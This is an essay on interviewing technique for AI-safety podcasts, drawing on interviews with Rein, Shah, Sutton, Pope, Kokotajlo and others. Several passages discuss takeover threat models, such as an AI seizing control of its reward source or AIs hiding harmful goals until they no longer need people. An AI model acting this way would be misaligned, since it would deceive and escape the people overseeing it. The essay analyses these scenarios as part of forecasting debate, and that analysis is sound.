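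With a constant risk of failure, the chance of finishing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. METR's curve is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), with β estimated for each model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which makes β about 1. Its chance of success on a four-hour task is then 6% with a constant risk and 19% on METR's curve.

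Rein agreed that METR's curve fitted better, and suggested this might be because some tasks carry a lower risk per minute than others, so more of the long ones succeed than any single rate predicts. The better fit was not a crux for him, because he still liked the constant-risk model for its simplicity and because it would go well with counting actions. He might not have said so if Filan hadn't remembered Chan's reply.

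Even a well-prepared host and guest forget things. Filan asked how the cost of running the models compared with paying a person. Rein thought the models were at least ten times cheaper on the longer tasks but wished he knew the exact numbers. Kwa and colleagues had already published that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an expert would. Patel's flashcards are meant for this sort of fact, though a host could also keep the paper open.

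### How preparation goes wrong

One fault is asking compound questions, which Harris complains that Wiblin does. In an example Harris made up, the host asks about a study's findings and the guest's future plans in a single question. Harris tries to keep guests to a couple of minutes at a time so that the episode sounds like a conversation, and nobody can answer both parts that quickly.

Thorough preparation may also lead hosts to combine questions more often, since a host with pages of questions and limited time has a strong reason to do so. Filan's two-part question about messiness illustrates the problem. Rein talked about better measures and never said whether he would keep length or messiness. The half he skipped asked for a definite claim that METR could have checked against its own data. Filan returned to the general subject about fifty minutes later, and Rein guessed that METR would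 keep using time horizons but adjust them for other factors. The choice between the two measures never came up again.

A prepared question can also displace a better one. When Rein mentioned a colleague who thought none of METR's tasks were messy, Filan could have asked what the colleague expected to happen on real work, or how Rein would answer him. Instead he asked about the correlation diagrams, which he had clearly studied. They were interesting, but the answer mattered less.

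Other questions are hard for the audience to follow. Harris says the team sometimes becomes so absorbed in a topic that they understand a conversation easily, then play it to someone new who can't follow it at all. Filan's question about the diagrams would be difficult for a listener who hadn't seen them. He takes more care early in the episode, when he asks for a task that takes people seconds, one that takes minutes and one that takes hours, and asks which models first managed the easier ones.

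The simple questions also helped Rein. He first guessed that models became able to do tasks of about 15 minutes around 2022. Then he counted back from the current two hours, halving the length every seven months, and changed his answer to the middle of 2023.

Finally, a host who has read widely may want to explain a theory of his own. More than an hour into the episode, Filan spent about six minutes on *Inventing Temperature*, a book about how scientists learned to measure heat, though he admitted that he had read most of one chapter. The scientists needed something that always happened at the same temperature, and boiling water turned out to be unreliable. One of them removed the air bubbles and other irregularities and could then heat water far above 100°C before it boiled. Steam was steadier, but only because dust in the air gave it something to condense on. Filan wondered whether AI capabilities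 were similar, with a lot of messy detail producing a smooth trend.

Rein loved the idea but neither adopted nor disputed it. He had just said he was pessimistic about breaking AI abilities down into simple, isolated tests, so the theory supported what he already thought and gave him nothing to defend. In the accountability experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people who had not yet committed to a view moved towards the one they expected their listener to hold. This is a reason for a host to ask first and explain his theory afterwards. Still, the digression was useful because it prompted Rein to mention the constant-risk model, which led to the exchange about Chan's reply.

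Patel says the podcast has trained him not to make assertions, but to invite the guest to make a point that Patel can then question. This conflicts slightly with writing a hot take before each interview. A host can do both by using his own view to find weak points in the guest's and stating it only when the guest needs an opponent, as Patel did when he told Greenblatt why he expected shortages of computing power and data to slow AI progress.

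### Preparing with language models

Patel questions language models throughout the week. He asks them why something is true, what to read about it, and what context would clarify a confusing paragraph. His account is the only detailed one of the three. Wiblin and Harris described their routine around 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Filan and Rein discuss what models can do but don't say whether Filan used one to prepare.

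Patel's other remarks suggest some limits to the models, though he does not say what they do badly. A model can explain how a reward changes a network's weights as soon as someone asks, but Patel read for days before he realised he needed to ask. A model trained on published text could not have told him what Sutskever's company was doing in private. A model could write the algorithm for him in minutes, but he would lose the benefit of coding it himself, which comes from getting stuck.

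Patel may also be a poor judge of how much the models help him. Rein told Filan about a METR trial in which experienced programmers worked about 20% more slowly with AI tools and badly misjudged the effect. Programming is different from preparing an interview, and the tools have improved since, but a host who feels a model has taught him a subject could be making the same mistake. He could test himself by explaining the subject to a friend without the model's help, as Patel sometimes does with his hot takes.

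## Restating the guest's view and putting the strongest objection

A host who has done the reading knows roughly what the guest believes and who disagrees. To find out what the belief depends on, the host has to tell the guest some of this and see how they react. People call almost any careful statement of someone else's view "steelmanning", including at least three things hosts do that can each bring out different information.

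### Restatements, relayed objections and steelmen

In a restatement, the host tells the guest what the guest seems to think and asks for corrections. It should include the guest's reasoning, as in "you expect Y because of X", since X could be the crux. The host revises the restatement until the guest accepts it, then asks what would follow if X were false. Listeners usually learn more from a correction than from a "yes", because guests may agree out of politeness or because the summary is too vague to be wrong. A guest who says "no, only Z" has shown which of two similar claims matters.

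To relay an objection, the host names the critic, gives the critic's reason in terms the critic would accept, and asks the guest which step is false. The host then gives the answer the critic would probably make. Filan did this briefly when he put Chan's reply about METR's curve to Rein. Relaying an objection helps with the opponent test, and if the critic's view depends on a step being true and the guest's view depends on it being false, the host has found a double crux.

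A steelman is a stronger version of an existing argument, built by the host for or against the guest's view. The host replaces the argument's weakest step with a better one, says that the new version is the host's own, and asks whether the guest accepts it. This can show whether the guest's conclusion would hold without the guest's original argument, or reveal an objection that critics have missed.

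But a steelman can also hide a crux. Carla, from the earlier example, is 90% confident that there will be no AI catastrophe, and would be 95% confident with warning signs and 45% confident without them. Suppose the host suggests that companies could contain a dangerous system even without warning, and this persuades Carla enough to raise her confidence without the signs to 80%. The difference the signs make would then shrink from 50 points to 15, and her overall confidence would rise to 93.5% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80). Listeners would conclude that warning signs matter little to Carla, which was false when the interview began. The host can avoid this by asking what she would think without the signs before offering her another reason.

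### Caplan's test and the case against steelmanning

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in a post published by Econlib (2011) and also on Bet On It as *The Ideological Turing Test*. In the original Turing test, a computer passes if a judge who converses with it and a person cannot reliably tell which is which. Caplan was responding to the economist Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but not the reverse. Caplan doubted this and proposed that he join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters.

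He thought the results would also be evidence about who is right. A position is less likely to be true if many people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be true if nearly everyone who can explain it agrees with it. He admitted that this works less well for highly idiosyncratic views, and that a fair comparison needs people from the same field.

A podcast has much weaker controls than Caplan's chat room. The guest is the only judge, knows which statement came from the host, and may accept a mediocre summary to keep the conversation moving. The guest's approval is therefore weak evidence that the host could pass the test.

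Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, argued in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022) that people who disagree should look for cruxes and try to pass each other's ideological Turing tests, meaning that each can describe the other's beliefs and reasoning correctly, though not necessarily in the other's jargon. He thinks they should steelman only occasionally, to think of new ideas. His main point is that what a person believes is a factual question. Someone who restates a person's mistaken belief as a more sensible one makes it harder to notice the mistake and to understand why the person acts as they do. Bensinger quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who found that "steel-man" versions of his arguments rarely resembled his actual views.

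He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could cause human extinction, on a technique that hosts could borrow. If you agree with someone's conclusion but doubt their reason for it, you can tell them you believe it for a different reason and ask whether that is good enough to move on. They may answer that their exact argument matters later. Suppose a guest expects governments to force AI companies to slow down, and the host thinks insurers are more likely to do it. If the guest is happy to continue on that basis, the host learns that the rest of the argument doesn't depend on governments. The guest might instead object that the next step is a plan for regulators, in which case it does.

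The best reply is Zack M. Davis's *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). Davis says he usually wants to know about the world, and other people's beliefs interest him mainly as information about it. He could not pass as a believer in extrasensory perception and sees no need to learn how. He would not want critics to have to pass as believers in his own views before criticising him, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes. He considers improving someone's argument as ordinary as improving a colleague's code before using it. He grants that some people who think they are steelmanning make the argument worse, and that the right remedy is then to ask them to repeat the original, but he thinks a conversation that often needs this is going badly.

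Davis is probably right about two people working on a problem together. If the repaired criticism exposes a weakness in his theory, it doesn't matter much that the critic never thought of it. But an interviewer first needs to find out what the guest believes, because that is what listeners came to hear. Bensinger's advice therefore fits the early part of an interview better, and Davis's fits the later part. Once the guest has accepted the host's statement of their view, the host can look for the strongest objection from any source, including the host's own ideas. If the host looks for objections first, it's unclear whose argument the guest ends up defending.

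### Pope and a theory that is easy to misstate

Restatement is especially useful when listeners could easily confuse a theory with a more familiar one, as they could with shard theory, an account of how values form. Filan (2023) interviewed Quintin Pope, who developed the theory with Alex Turner. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile, and whose brain's reward centre activates. The brain then strengthens and generalises the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. The result is a "shard", an influence on the person's decisions that certain situations activate.

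A host might restate this as "people learn to want reward", which is a different theory. On CHAI's account, the reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it, so the person can end up caring about the friendship. Pope could correct the mistake in a sentence, and the correction would matter because an AI that wanted reward itself would have a motive to seize control of whatever provides the rewards, while one that had acquired many separate influences might not.

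Filan also restated the view in his introduction, describing shard theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime, whereas CHAI's summary is about how values form in the human brain. Filan's version highlights the most likely crux, which is whether training a neural network is much like growing up. If it isn't, the theory could be right about friendship and not apply to AI. He listed the topics as what shard theory is, what it implies about humans and neural networks, and what follows for making AI safe. Like Greenblatt's argument about automated research, this is a chain of steps, and the conclusions about safety depend on the comparison between people and networks.

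The comparison also has an opponent in Sutton, who told Patel in 2025 that supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples of the correct response, does not happen in nature. Language models learn this way from human text. Sutton would presumably accept Pope's view that reward shapes behaviour, but doubt that a language model's training resembles anything in childhood. A host interviewing Pope now could raise that objection and ask whether the theory needs children and language models to learn alike in this respect, or whether it is enough that companies later train the models with rewards.

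### Shah and objections from both directions

A guest with a moderate view has opponents on both sides. In 2023, Wiblin and Harris published *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, an interview whose full title describes Shah as trying to hear out "both AI doomers and doubters" fairly. In his description of the episode, Wiblin places Shah somewhere in the middle, troubled by ways things could go wrong but not convinced that there were very strong reasons to expect a terrible outcome.

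A host will struggle to find the crux of Shah's view by asking what it rests on, because part of the view is that he has not found a strong enough argument for the pessimists' conclusion. He could answer by listing arguments that failed to convince him. The host can learn more by presenting the pessimists' arguments one at a time and asking which step fails. The sceptics' arguments need the same treatment, because Shah is more worried than the sceptics and must reject some step in their reassurances. He probably has at least two cruxes, one separating him from the pessimists and one from the sceptics, and a host who raises only one side's objections can find only one of them.

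Wiblin and Harris spent about ten minutes on Shah's disagreements with other machine learning researchers and, later, about thirteen minutes on optimism and pessimism. Shah also set out what he saw as the strongest cases for and against slowing down AI research. When a guest does this, the host can test the guest's understanding of the opponents by asking whether a particular person who wants to stop AI research would agree that the guest has described their reasons. Without that check, listeners learn only how the argument looks to someone in the middle.

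When the host argues both sides well, it is also harder to tell what the host thinks. Going by the accountability experiment, this should encourage Shah to think more fully about questions he had not already answered in public.

The likely crux is easier to see in another interview, recorded in December 2025. Wiblin pushed back on Shah's optimism and asked what it would take to change his mind. Shah considered catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues harmful goals that its makers did not intend, plausible but unlikely. He expected people to see problems coming, because researchers can already practise overseeing systems that outperform them and working out what happens inside a neural network. He acknowledged some risk when AIs become powerful enough to take over, because methods that had worked until then might stop working.

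Shah's optimism therefore seems to depend on whether the systems that researchers can safely study are similar enough to the dangerous ones. Shah expects that they are and many pessimists deny it, so this may be a double crux. It is close to the invented disagreement between Ana and Ben about warning signs. Shah and his interviewer also discussed why success in aligning present models is not strong evidence about superhuman ones. If Shah accepts that, objecting that today's models only appear well behaved would miss his main reason for optimism, which is that researchers can keep testing and correcting their methods. A better objection would describe a fault that could not appear in any weaker system.

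Shah also told Wiblin that researchers mostly know what safety work is needed, and that the bigger difficulty is getting it done within the competing constraints of a frontier AI company. Google DeepMind has little reason to welcome this claim, so his making it is some evidence that he was speaking freely.

### Sutton and a crux that Patel nearly reached

Patel's September 2025 interview with Sutton shows how hard it is to restate a view while arguing against it. Companies first train large language models to predict human text and then, increasingly, reward them for completing tasks. Many researchers expect some version of this to lead to AGI, but Sutton considers it a dead end. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argues that methods that take advantage of growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Others have cited it to support scaling up language models.

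In *Richard Sutton*, Patel proposed a crux less than three minutes into the conversation. He told Sutton that some people say imitating human text gives a model a good prior, meaning reasonable first guesses that it can improve through experience. Sutton disagreed. He said that a prior is an initial belief about the truth, and that a model trained on text has no truth to check its beliefs against because it has no goal that would make one thing better to say than another. They then argued about whether predicting the next word counts as a goal and whether a model can be surprised.

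After about eleven minutes, Patel said that Sutton's latest answer didn't seem like the crux, because his opponents also expect most future computing power to go into learning from experience. He asked why that learning couldn't start from a language model. Sutton gave a new answer, that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that people become psychologically locked into the approach and that researchers with more scalable methods overtake them.

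Sutton had now given two arguments with different implications. If a language model has no truth to check its guesses against, it cannot be a proper starting point, however well researchers use it. If the problem is that people become locked in, a language model could be a good starting point, and Sutton is predicting that its builders will fail to move on. A company that did move on would refute that prediction but not the argument about truth. Patel could have found out which argument Sutton relied on by restating his view once more: "So a language model could work as a start, and you are betting that people won't leave it behind?" Instead he asked what the scalable method was, and Sutton went back to the argument about goals.

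Nearly forty minutes later, Sutton described the bitter lesson as an observation about 70 years of history that need not apply to the next 70. He was talking about research after AGI, so he wasn't contradicting himself, but a host who remembered the earlier answer could have asked why he trusted the pattern to hold for language models.

Patel did better when he attributed a view to a named person and gave the details. He and Sutton had been contradicting each other about whether infants imitate adults. Patel then described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on how people in the Arctic learn to hunt seals. Nobody could reason out all the steps alone, including how to prepare the food so that it isn't poisonous, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton said he saw it the same way, but called imitation "a small thing on top of" learning by trial and error and by prediction. So they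 agreed that people imitate but disagreed about how much that matters for building AI. Sutton thought that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, while Patel wanted to explain why humans can go to the moon and other animals can't.

Sutton also made an unexpected admission after a question from Toby Ord. Patel relayed Ord's observation that MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, had to train separately for each game, and asked whether reinforcement learning can learn only one thing at a time. Sutton answered that MuZero's designers had never tried to build one agent for all the games. When Patel asked whether reinforcement learning had ever shown as much transfer between situations as a general agent would need, Sutton said that nobody was seeing transfer and that no existing method was good at it. The admission is more credible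 because the lack of transfer is a problem for his own approach as well as for language models.

Patel first offered to paraphrase Sutton after 36 minutes. He had begun to say that models generalise well as a result of some sculpting, but Sutton interrupted before he could finish, saying "Humans did it." Patel asked whether they meant different things by "generalization", since models had progressed from failing at simple sums to solving olympiad problems. After some resistance, Sutton gave a definition. Finding a problem's only solution doesn't count, but a system generalises well if several solutions fit what it has seen and it picks one that also works elsewhere.

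Patel could now offer an example that fitted the definition. He said that programmers can usually meet a specification in many ways, and that the models were getting better at choosing designs developers like. Sutton replied that nothing in the training algorithm would cause this and that people had adjusted the models until they generalised. The restatement was unfinished, but it still raised the question of how much of the improvement comes from the algorithm and how much from researchers choosing what works.

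Sutton gave the clearest restatement in the conversation. When Patel struggled to ask how many bits per second a person picks up at work, Sutton suggested that he might be asking how a reward, which carries so little information, could teach everything a worker needs to know. He then answered that an agent learns from everything it senses and builds a model of what its actions lead to, with reward as a small but crucial part.

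### Patel's second attempt

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel says he understands Sutton's view much better than he did during the conversation. He presents a steelman of it and apologises to Sutton for any errors. In Patel's version, companies use most of a language model's computing power to run it, and it learns nothing while it runs. Its training data, equivalent to tens of thousands of years of human experience, all comes from people, as do the tasks on which companies later train it with rewards. It learns what a person would say next, so a model trained on the texts of 1900 could not come up with relativity. On this view, AI needs a new architecture that learns continually, without a separate training phase.

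The steelman is clearer than anything Patel said to Sutton directly, but it might not pass an ideological Turing test. It leaves out Sutton's complaint about generalisation, and it leaves out goals, though Sutton had told Patel that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence". It ends with continual learning, which Patel calls his hobby horse. Sutton had raised the subject himself, but Patel built the steelman around the part of Sutton's view that he already shared, which is a mild case of what Bensinger warns about.

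Patel then explains where he still disagrees. He treats imitation as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which the model guesses the next word and gets a reward for being close. He also compares AlphaGo, a DeepMind system that began by learning from human Go games, with its successor AlphaZero, which used none. AlphaZero was better, but both were superhuman, so starting with human data did not stop AlphaGo from reaching that level.

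Patel needed this objection when Sutton said that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly. When AlphaZero came up later in the interview, Sutton took it as evidence for leaving human knowledge out. Their readings are compatible if Sutton means that methods which learn only from experience win in the end, and Patel means that a system which starts from human data could still reach AGI first. Patel nearly says this himself, since he expects that if language models get there first, the systems they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

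For Patel, much then depends on whether continual learning can be added to a language model. He mentions letting the model choose when to train itself on new material. He says he is agnostic about whether this would work, and that researchers have told him the most naive approach does not. People can test whether continual learning can be added, so the claim does well on the evidence test. But it may not be a crux for Sutton. A language model that learned continually might still lack what he means by a goal, and then he would have no reason to change his mind. Because Patel left goals out of the steelman, a reader could easily mistake Patel's crux for Sutton's.

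One listener, who mostly disagreed with Sutton, proposed a different reading in the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site. On this reading, imitation spreads a skill quickly but produces no new knowledge, because someone had to work out how to hunt seals before anyone could copy the method. This is easier to defend than Sutton's claims about infants, and it raises an empirical question, whether a system that starts from human text can go on to discover things no person knew. Sutton would have to accept this reading before it could be treated as his view.

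### How a fair hearing becomes a performance

Hosts often soften an objection until it no longer challenges the guest's view. "Some people worry that this could be dangerous. What would you say to them?" names no critic and gives no reason, and most guests have answered it many times. A host who knows the stock reply can begin with the critic's response to it. Hosts can also defend an objection through one more exchange without believing it, but saying they don't believe it weakens the objection, because the guest then knows that nobody present will defend it.

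Patel avoided this problem with Sutton by arguing for the opposing view at length, and mostly sincerely. At one point Sutton said that they were not arguing, only sharing different ways of thinking, and Patel answered that he found argument useful. Arguing produced the exchange about seals and the definition of generalisation. But Patel kept moving to the next objection before Sutton had accepted any restatement of his position, which is probably why the two arguments about starting from language models were never clearly separated.

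A host may also steelman a view to look fair. Bensinger complains that "charity" confuses being friendly with describing someone's beliefs accurately, and an audience can easily make the same mistake when a host describes an opponent's view generously. A commenter on Davis's post describes people who are "performing dialogue" by presenting the version of a position that seems strongest to them and never engaging with the one the other person holds. Guests can do this too. A guest who explains both sides gracefully and ends up in the middle will sound reasonable even if neither side would recognise its own arguments.

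A reader of a transcript can judge why the host restated the guest's view by looking at the next question. A host who wanted to check the restatement will change that question when the guest corrects it, as Patel did after Sutton defined generalisation. If the host would have asked the same question whatever the guest said, the restatement was probably for the audience.

Caplan's test could settle some of these cases. Someone could take a passage in which a host or guest states the pessimists' argument, mix it with five passages by actual pessimists, remove the names and ask a group of pessimists which one isn't by a pessimist. If 30 people guessed at random, about five would pick the right passage. If 25 picked it, the speaker had described a view that its holders don't recognise.

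## Asking for a concrete scenario

A guest can agree with a host's restatement of their view even when the view has a gap in it. For example, both may fail to notice that "AIs will automate AI research, and then progress will explode" leaves out how the first step leads to the second. A host can find the gap by asking the guest to describe, in order, what AIs can do this year, what that makes possible next year, and how long each stage takes. An opponent can then reject a particular stage, which makes the opponent test easier to apply.

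Authors can find gaps in their own thinking by writing a scenario in stages. Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, published "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021. He had meant to continue past the arrival of AGI, but when he reached 2027, where AIs start to automate AI research, he became so confused that he deleted the last chapter.

His second attempt was AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that he and several others published in April 2025. The blogger Scott Alexander helped write it, and said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he hoped it would at least get people "talking specifics about why they disagree". Patel interviewed both men in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* when the scenario came out. That month he also interviewed Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who expected AGI decades later. They had just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work and in which Patel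 has invested. Patel asked both pairs some of the same questions, so we can see where their stories diverge.

### From five times to a thousand times

Kokotajlo and his co-authors measure AI's effect on research with a "progress multiplier", which is how many months of ordinary progress people make in one month of working with AIs. They expected a multiplier of about five in early 2027, counting only progress from better algorithms, not from more chips.

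Patel first applied this number to the past. If superhuman coders had existed in 2017, he asked, when would AI have reached its 2025 level? Kokotajlo said that researchers would still have had to stumble through the same discoveries, perhaps five times faster. Computing power would have grown at its usual speed, so he put overall progress at 2.5 times the normal rate, which would have shortened eight years of progress to a little over three. Patel found this plausible but asked how a multiplier of five becomes a thousand within a year.

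Kokotajlo described the intermediate steps as three milestones. A superhuman coder speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 5, a superhuman AI researcher by about 25, and a superintelligent researcher by hundreds or perhaps 1,000. For each milestone, his team estimated how long people would take to reach the next one, then divided by the speed-up available at that point. For example, a stage that would take people ten years would take two years with a multiplier of 5 and less than five months with a multiplier of 25.

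Patel could now object to a particular stage. He had heard that only 20 to 30 people at a leading company work on the core of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. He argued that if companies were short of researchers, they would hire every mathematics PhD from Harvard, and asked why a million AI researchers would help so much. Kokotajlo agreed that extra researchers bring massively diminishing returns. By mid-2027 in his scenario, the only limits on progress are the computing power available for experiments and "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. His multiplier of 25 therefore depends on AIs with better taste getting much more out of the same chips.

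Patel doubted that superintelligent AIs would quickly invent nanobots, and Kokotajlo replied that nanobots make no real difference to the story. He cared about when AIs could run an industrial economy without people, because AIs with harmful goals would then no longer need to hide them. He asked Patel for a date, and Patel guessed 2040. "Ten years, basically, instead of one year," Kokotajlo said, adding that they agreed on the core model.

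Kokotajlo and Patel agreed that AIs would have to learn by building things in real factories. But they still disagreed about how fast the change would be, which Kokotajlo had earlier called the crux. The speed matters because a government with ten years to notice that its AIs are misbehaving has far more chances to respond than one with a single year.

### How far research can go without more computing power

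Erdil expected an AI that could do any remote job around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat sooner. Patel described the loop that Kokotajlo relies on. AIs find ways to run AIs with less compute, so a company can run more AI researchers and experiments on the same chips, which leads to further savings. Then he asked, "What is wrong with this logic?"

Besiroglu said it was a decent way to think about the problem but raised two doubts. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and estimates of how quickly this happens in software leave it unclear whether the loop would accelerate. He also thought that research depends heavily on experiments, which need computing power. Algorithms have improved at about the same rate as hardware for decades, and both sped up in the deep learning era. New methods tend to come from companies with many chips, and several of the most important,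 including the transformer design behind modern language models, were ways of using chips better.

Patel replied that the correlation might not be causal, since OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with less computing power. He also cited a survey by Kokotajlo in which AI researchers said that with a thirtieth of their computing power, they would make about a third of their usual progress. Erdil answered that nobody has seen a whole industry lose that much computing power, and that an individual researcher benefits from discoveries made by others who still have their chips.

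Some arithmetic supports Erdil's caution. Suppose a researcher's time is split between thinking and waiting for experiments, and that waiting takes 30 times as long with a thirtieth of the computing power. If the whole job then takes three times as long, waiting originally took about 7% of the time (0.93 + 30 × 0.07 ≈ 3). Even if thinking became instant, that 7% would remain, so progress could be at most about 14 times faster.

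But researchers might be able to make up for some missing experiments by thinking harder. Economists often model this with the formula Y = [(1 − a)R^ρ + aC^ρ]^(1/ρ), where Y is progress, R is research effort, C is computing power, a is the weight on computing power and ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. The waiting example has ρ = −1. If ρ is −0.2, the same survey answer implies a limit of nearly 1,000. Kokotajlo's multiplier of 25 is impossible if ρ is −1 but easy to reach if ρ is −0.2, and we can't tell from the survey which value is closer to the truth.

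Patel also asked both pairs for a historical case in which people greatly increased one input to production while the others stayed scarce. Kokotajlo, who said he was improvising, suggested the Industrial Revolution, when the amount of machinery began to grow much faster than the population. Erdil said that some inputs can replace one another, as when a manufacturer builds aircraft from a worse metal, but that a brilliant general with 100 soldiers won't get very far. The two pairs seem to disagree about how far better thinking can replace computing power and experiments.

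This disagreement also affects Erdil's view of pausing AI development. He doubts that a pause would help researchers make AI safe, partly because he thinks they would learn little with a fixed amount of computing power. He said researchers limited to 2016 computing budgets would have found none of the methods that later proved useful. Someone who expected taste to make up for missing chips would have a much better reason to want a pause. The claim passes the dependence and opponent tests, and it could pass the evidence test if companies published what happens when they give similar teams very different amounts of computing power. Besiroglu said he would love to see such results, though he thought they would not settle the matter because companies rarely make the imbalance large enough.

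Events had not settled the disagreement by October 2026. In AI 2027, AIs fully automate AI research in mid-2027. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That rise is faster than Erdil's date of 2045 would suggest, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Erdil's remark that no reasoning model had produced an interesting mathematical concept also looks weaker now that OpenAI has published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model, though a proof need not contain a new concept. However, companies have kept adding chips, so nobody has tested how far AI research can speed up without more chips.

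### Explaining how and explaining why

Psychologists have compared asking people how something would happen with asking why they believe it. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues asked 198 Americans about six policies, such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Participants rated how well they understood each policy, then explained step by step how two of them work. Their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a 7-point scale. Among those who also gave their position before and after explaining, the average distance from neutral fell from 1.41 to 1.28, out of a maximum of 3.

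In a second experiment, with 112 people, some explained how a policy works and others listed reasons for their position. Only those who explained became more moderate. In a third, 92 people could donate a 20-cent bonus to an advocacy group. Those who began with strong views were less likely to donate after explaining the policy than after giving reasons. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that explaining makes people face what they don't know, whereas reasons can come from values, hearsay or general principles.

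The effect on people's positions has not replicated well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran preregistered replications of the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 participants, and the third once, with 343. None of the key effects was statistically significant. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an atlas of replications, also lists a failed replication by Walker and colleagues in 2023. Later work found some moderation, but only on issues that people judge by consequences, not on those where they hold a value they refuse to trade away.

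People in Crawford and Ruscio's experiments still said they understood a policy less well after trying to explain it. Interviewers mainly need that part of the finding, because they are looking for the stage a guest can't explain, not trying to make the guest more moderate. It is less clear that experts react the same way. Kokotajlo's deleted chapter suggests they sometimes do, but he had to write for a long time before he reached the gap, and most guests have already practised explaining their theories. They may sound fluent about everything except the stage nobody has asked about before.

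Asking "how?" also helps little when a guest's objection is moral. If someone thinks it is wrong to build minds that could suffer, their objection doesn't depend on how fast AI research will go, and a month-by-month scenario would only distract from their crux.

### Why detail is persuasive

Alexander gave Patel a detailed argument that superintelligent AIs could be producing a million robots a month within a year. He compared this to the Second World War, when the United States took about three years to convert car factories and reach a rate of one bomber an hour. He argued that the managers of that effort made silly mistakes, and that superintelligent AIs would make fewer while governments raced to help them, so the work might go three times faster. The history makes the estimate easier to believe, but Alexander's estimate assumes that "everything goes right".

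The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the underlying error in 1983 and called it the conjunction fallacy. They asked some forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then end. The second group gave higher estimates on average, although relations end in every case where both things happen. The invasion provided a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

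A scenario with many stages has the same problem. Suppose a story has five stages: AIs become superhuman coders, they become superhuman researchers, their makers miss signs of harmful goals, the government deploys them widely, and they learn to manage without people. If each stage has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.8⁵, about 33%. A listener who finds every stage plausible may think the story is likely, when it is about twice as likely to fail at some stage as to happen.

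The chance of a catastrophe could be higher than 33%, because it could happen in other ways. When a guest admits that one stage might fail, the host should ask whether another route could still lead to catastrophe, since a stage that the guest can easily replace is not much of a crux.

More than an hour and a quarter into the interview, Alexander said there was only about a 20% chance that things would go as fast as the scenario. He called the speed Kokotajlo's estimate and said he was defending it against someone who thought it impossible. Until then, a listener could easily have assumed that he expected the scenario to happen. Hosts should ask early whether a guest is predicting a scenario or only defending it as possible.

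Erdil gave Patel a historical example of the danger. He said that before the Second World War, the British government expected bombing to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties within weeks. Six years of bombing caused fewer, because daytime bombers were shot down, night bombers mostly missed, and firefighters put out many of the fires. Patel objected that a single raid on Tokyo had killed 84,000 people, and Erdil answered that the forecast was still wrong by something like a factor of 100. Bombers did become terribly destructive, but later than the planners expected.

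Alexander would reply that sceptics' predictions also depend on unstated steps. He told Patel that people treat "nothing ever happens" as the neutral position, although it would require AI progress to stop for some reason after years of steady improvement. Interviewers therefore have good reason to ask sceptics for a scenario too.

Besiroglu's case for late AGI does have stages. He counted roughly one major new capability every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in training compute, and thought several were still missing, perhaps including long-term coherence and agency. Three more at that pace would take only nine years, well short of 2045. But he also thought the world could afford only another 1,000 to 10,000 times more compute, enough for about one more capability at the old rate. His late date therefore depends on each new capability still needing about a thousand times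 more compute. Patel challenged this assumption by pointing out that companies had added reasoning to language models with a small fraction of their total compute.

### When a guest won't enter the story

Guests often reject the premise of a question. Patel told Alexander that each stage of AI development since 2021 had been harder than the strongest optimists expected, and asked why the next ones wouldn't be harder still. Alexander said he absolutely rejected the idea that everybody had always been too optimistic. He said that surveys of experts had been too pessimistic, and that the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its date for AGI from about 2050 to 2030. This was good evidence about typical forecasters, but Patel had asked about the most optimistic ones. Patel let the point go, so listeners never heard why the next stages would be easier. He could have accepted the correction and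 still asked, "Suppose most people were too pessimistic. Bigger training runs still took longer than the companies hoped. Where in 2027 could that happen again?"

A guest can also give a wide range of dates. Patel doubted that a huge organisation of AIs could learn to run itself within months, and Kokotajlo said that it might take 18 months instead of six, or perhaps only two. He was honest about his uncertainty, but a stage that can take any length of time is hard to dispute. The host can ask what the guest would advise a government to do differently if the stage took five years. If the answer is "nothing", the stage's speed is not a crux for the advice.

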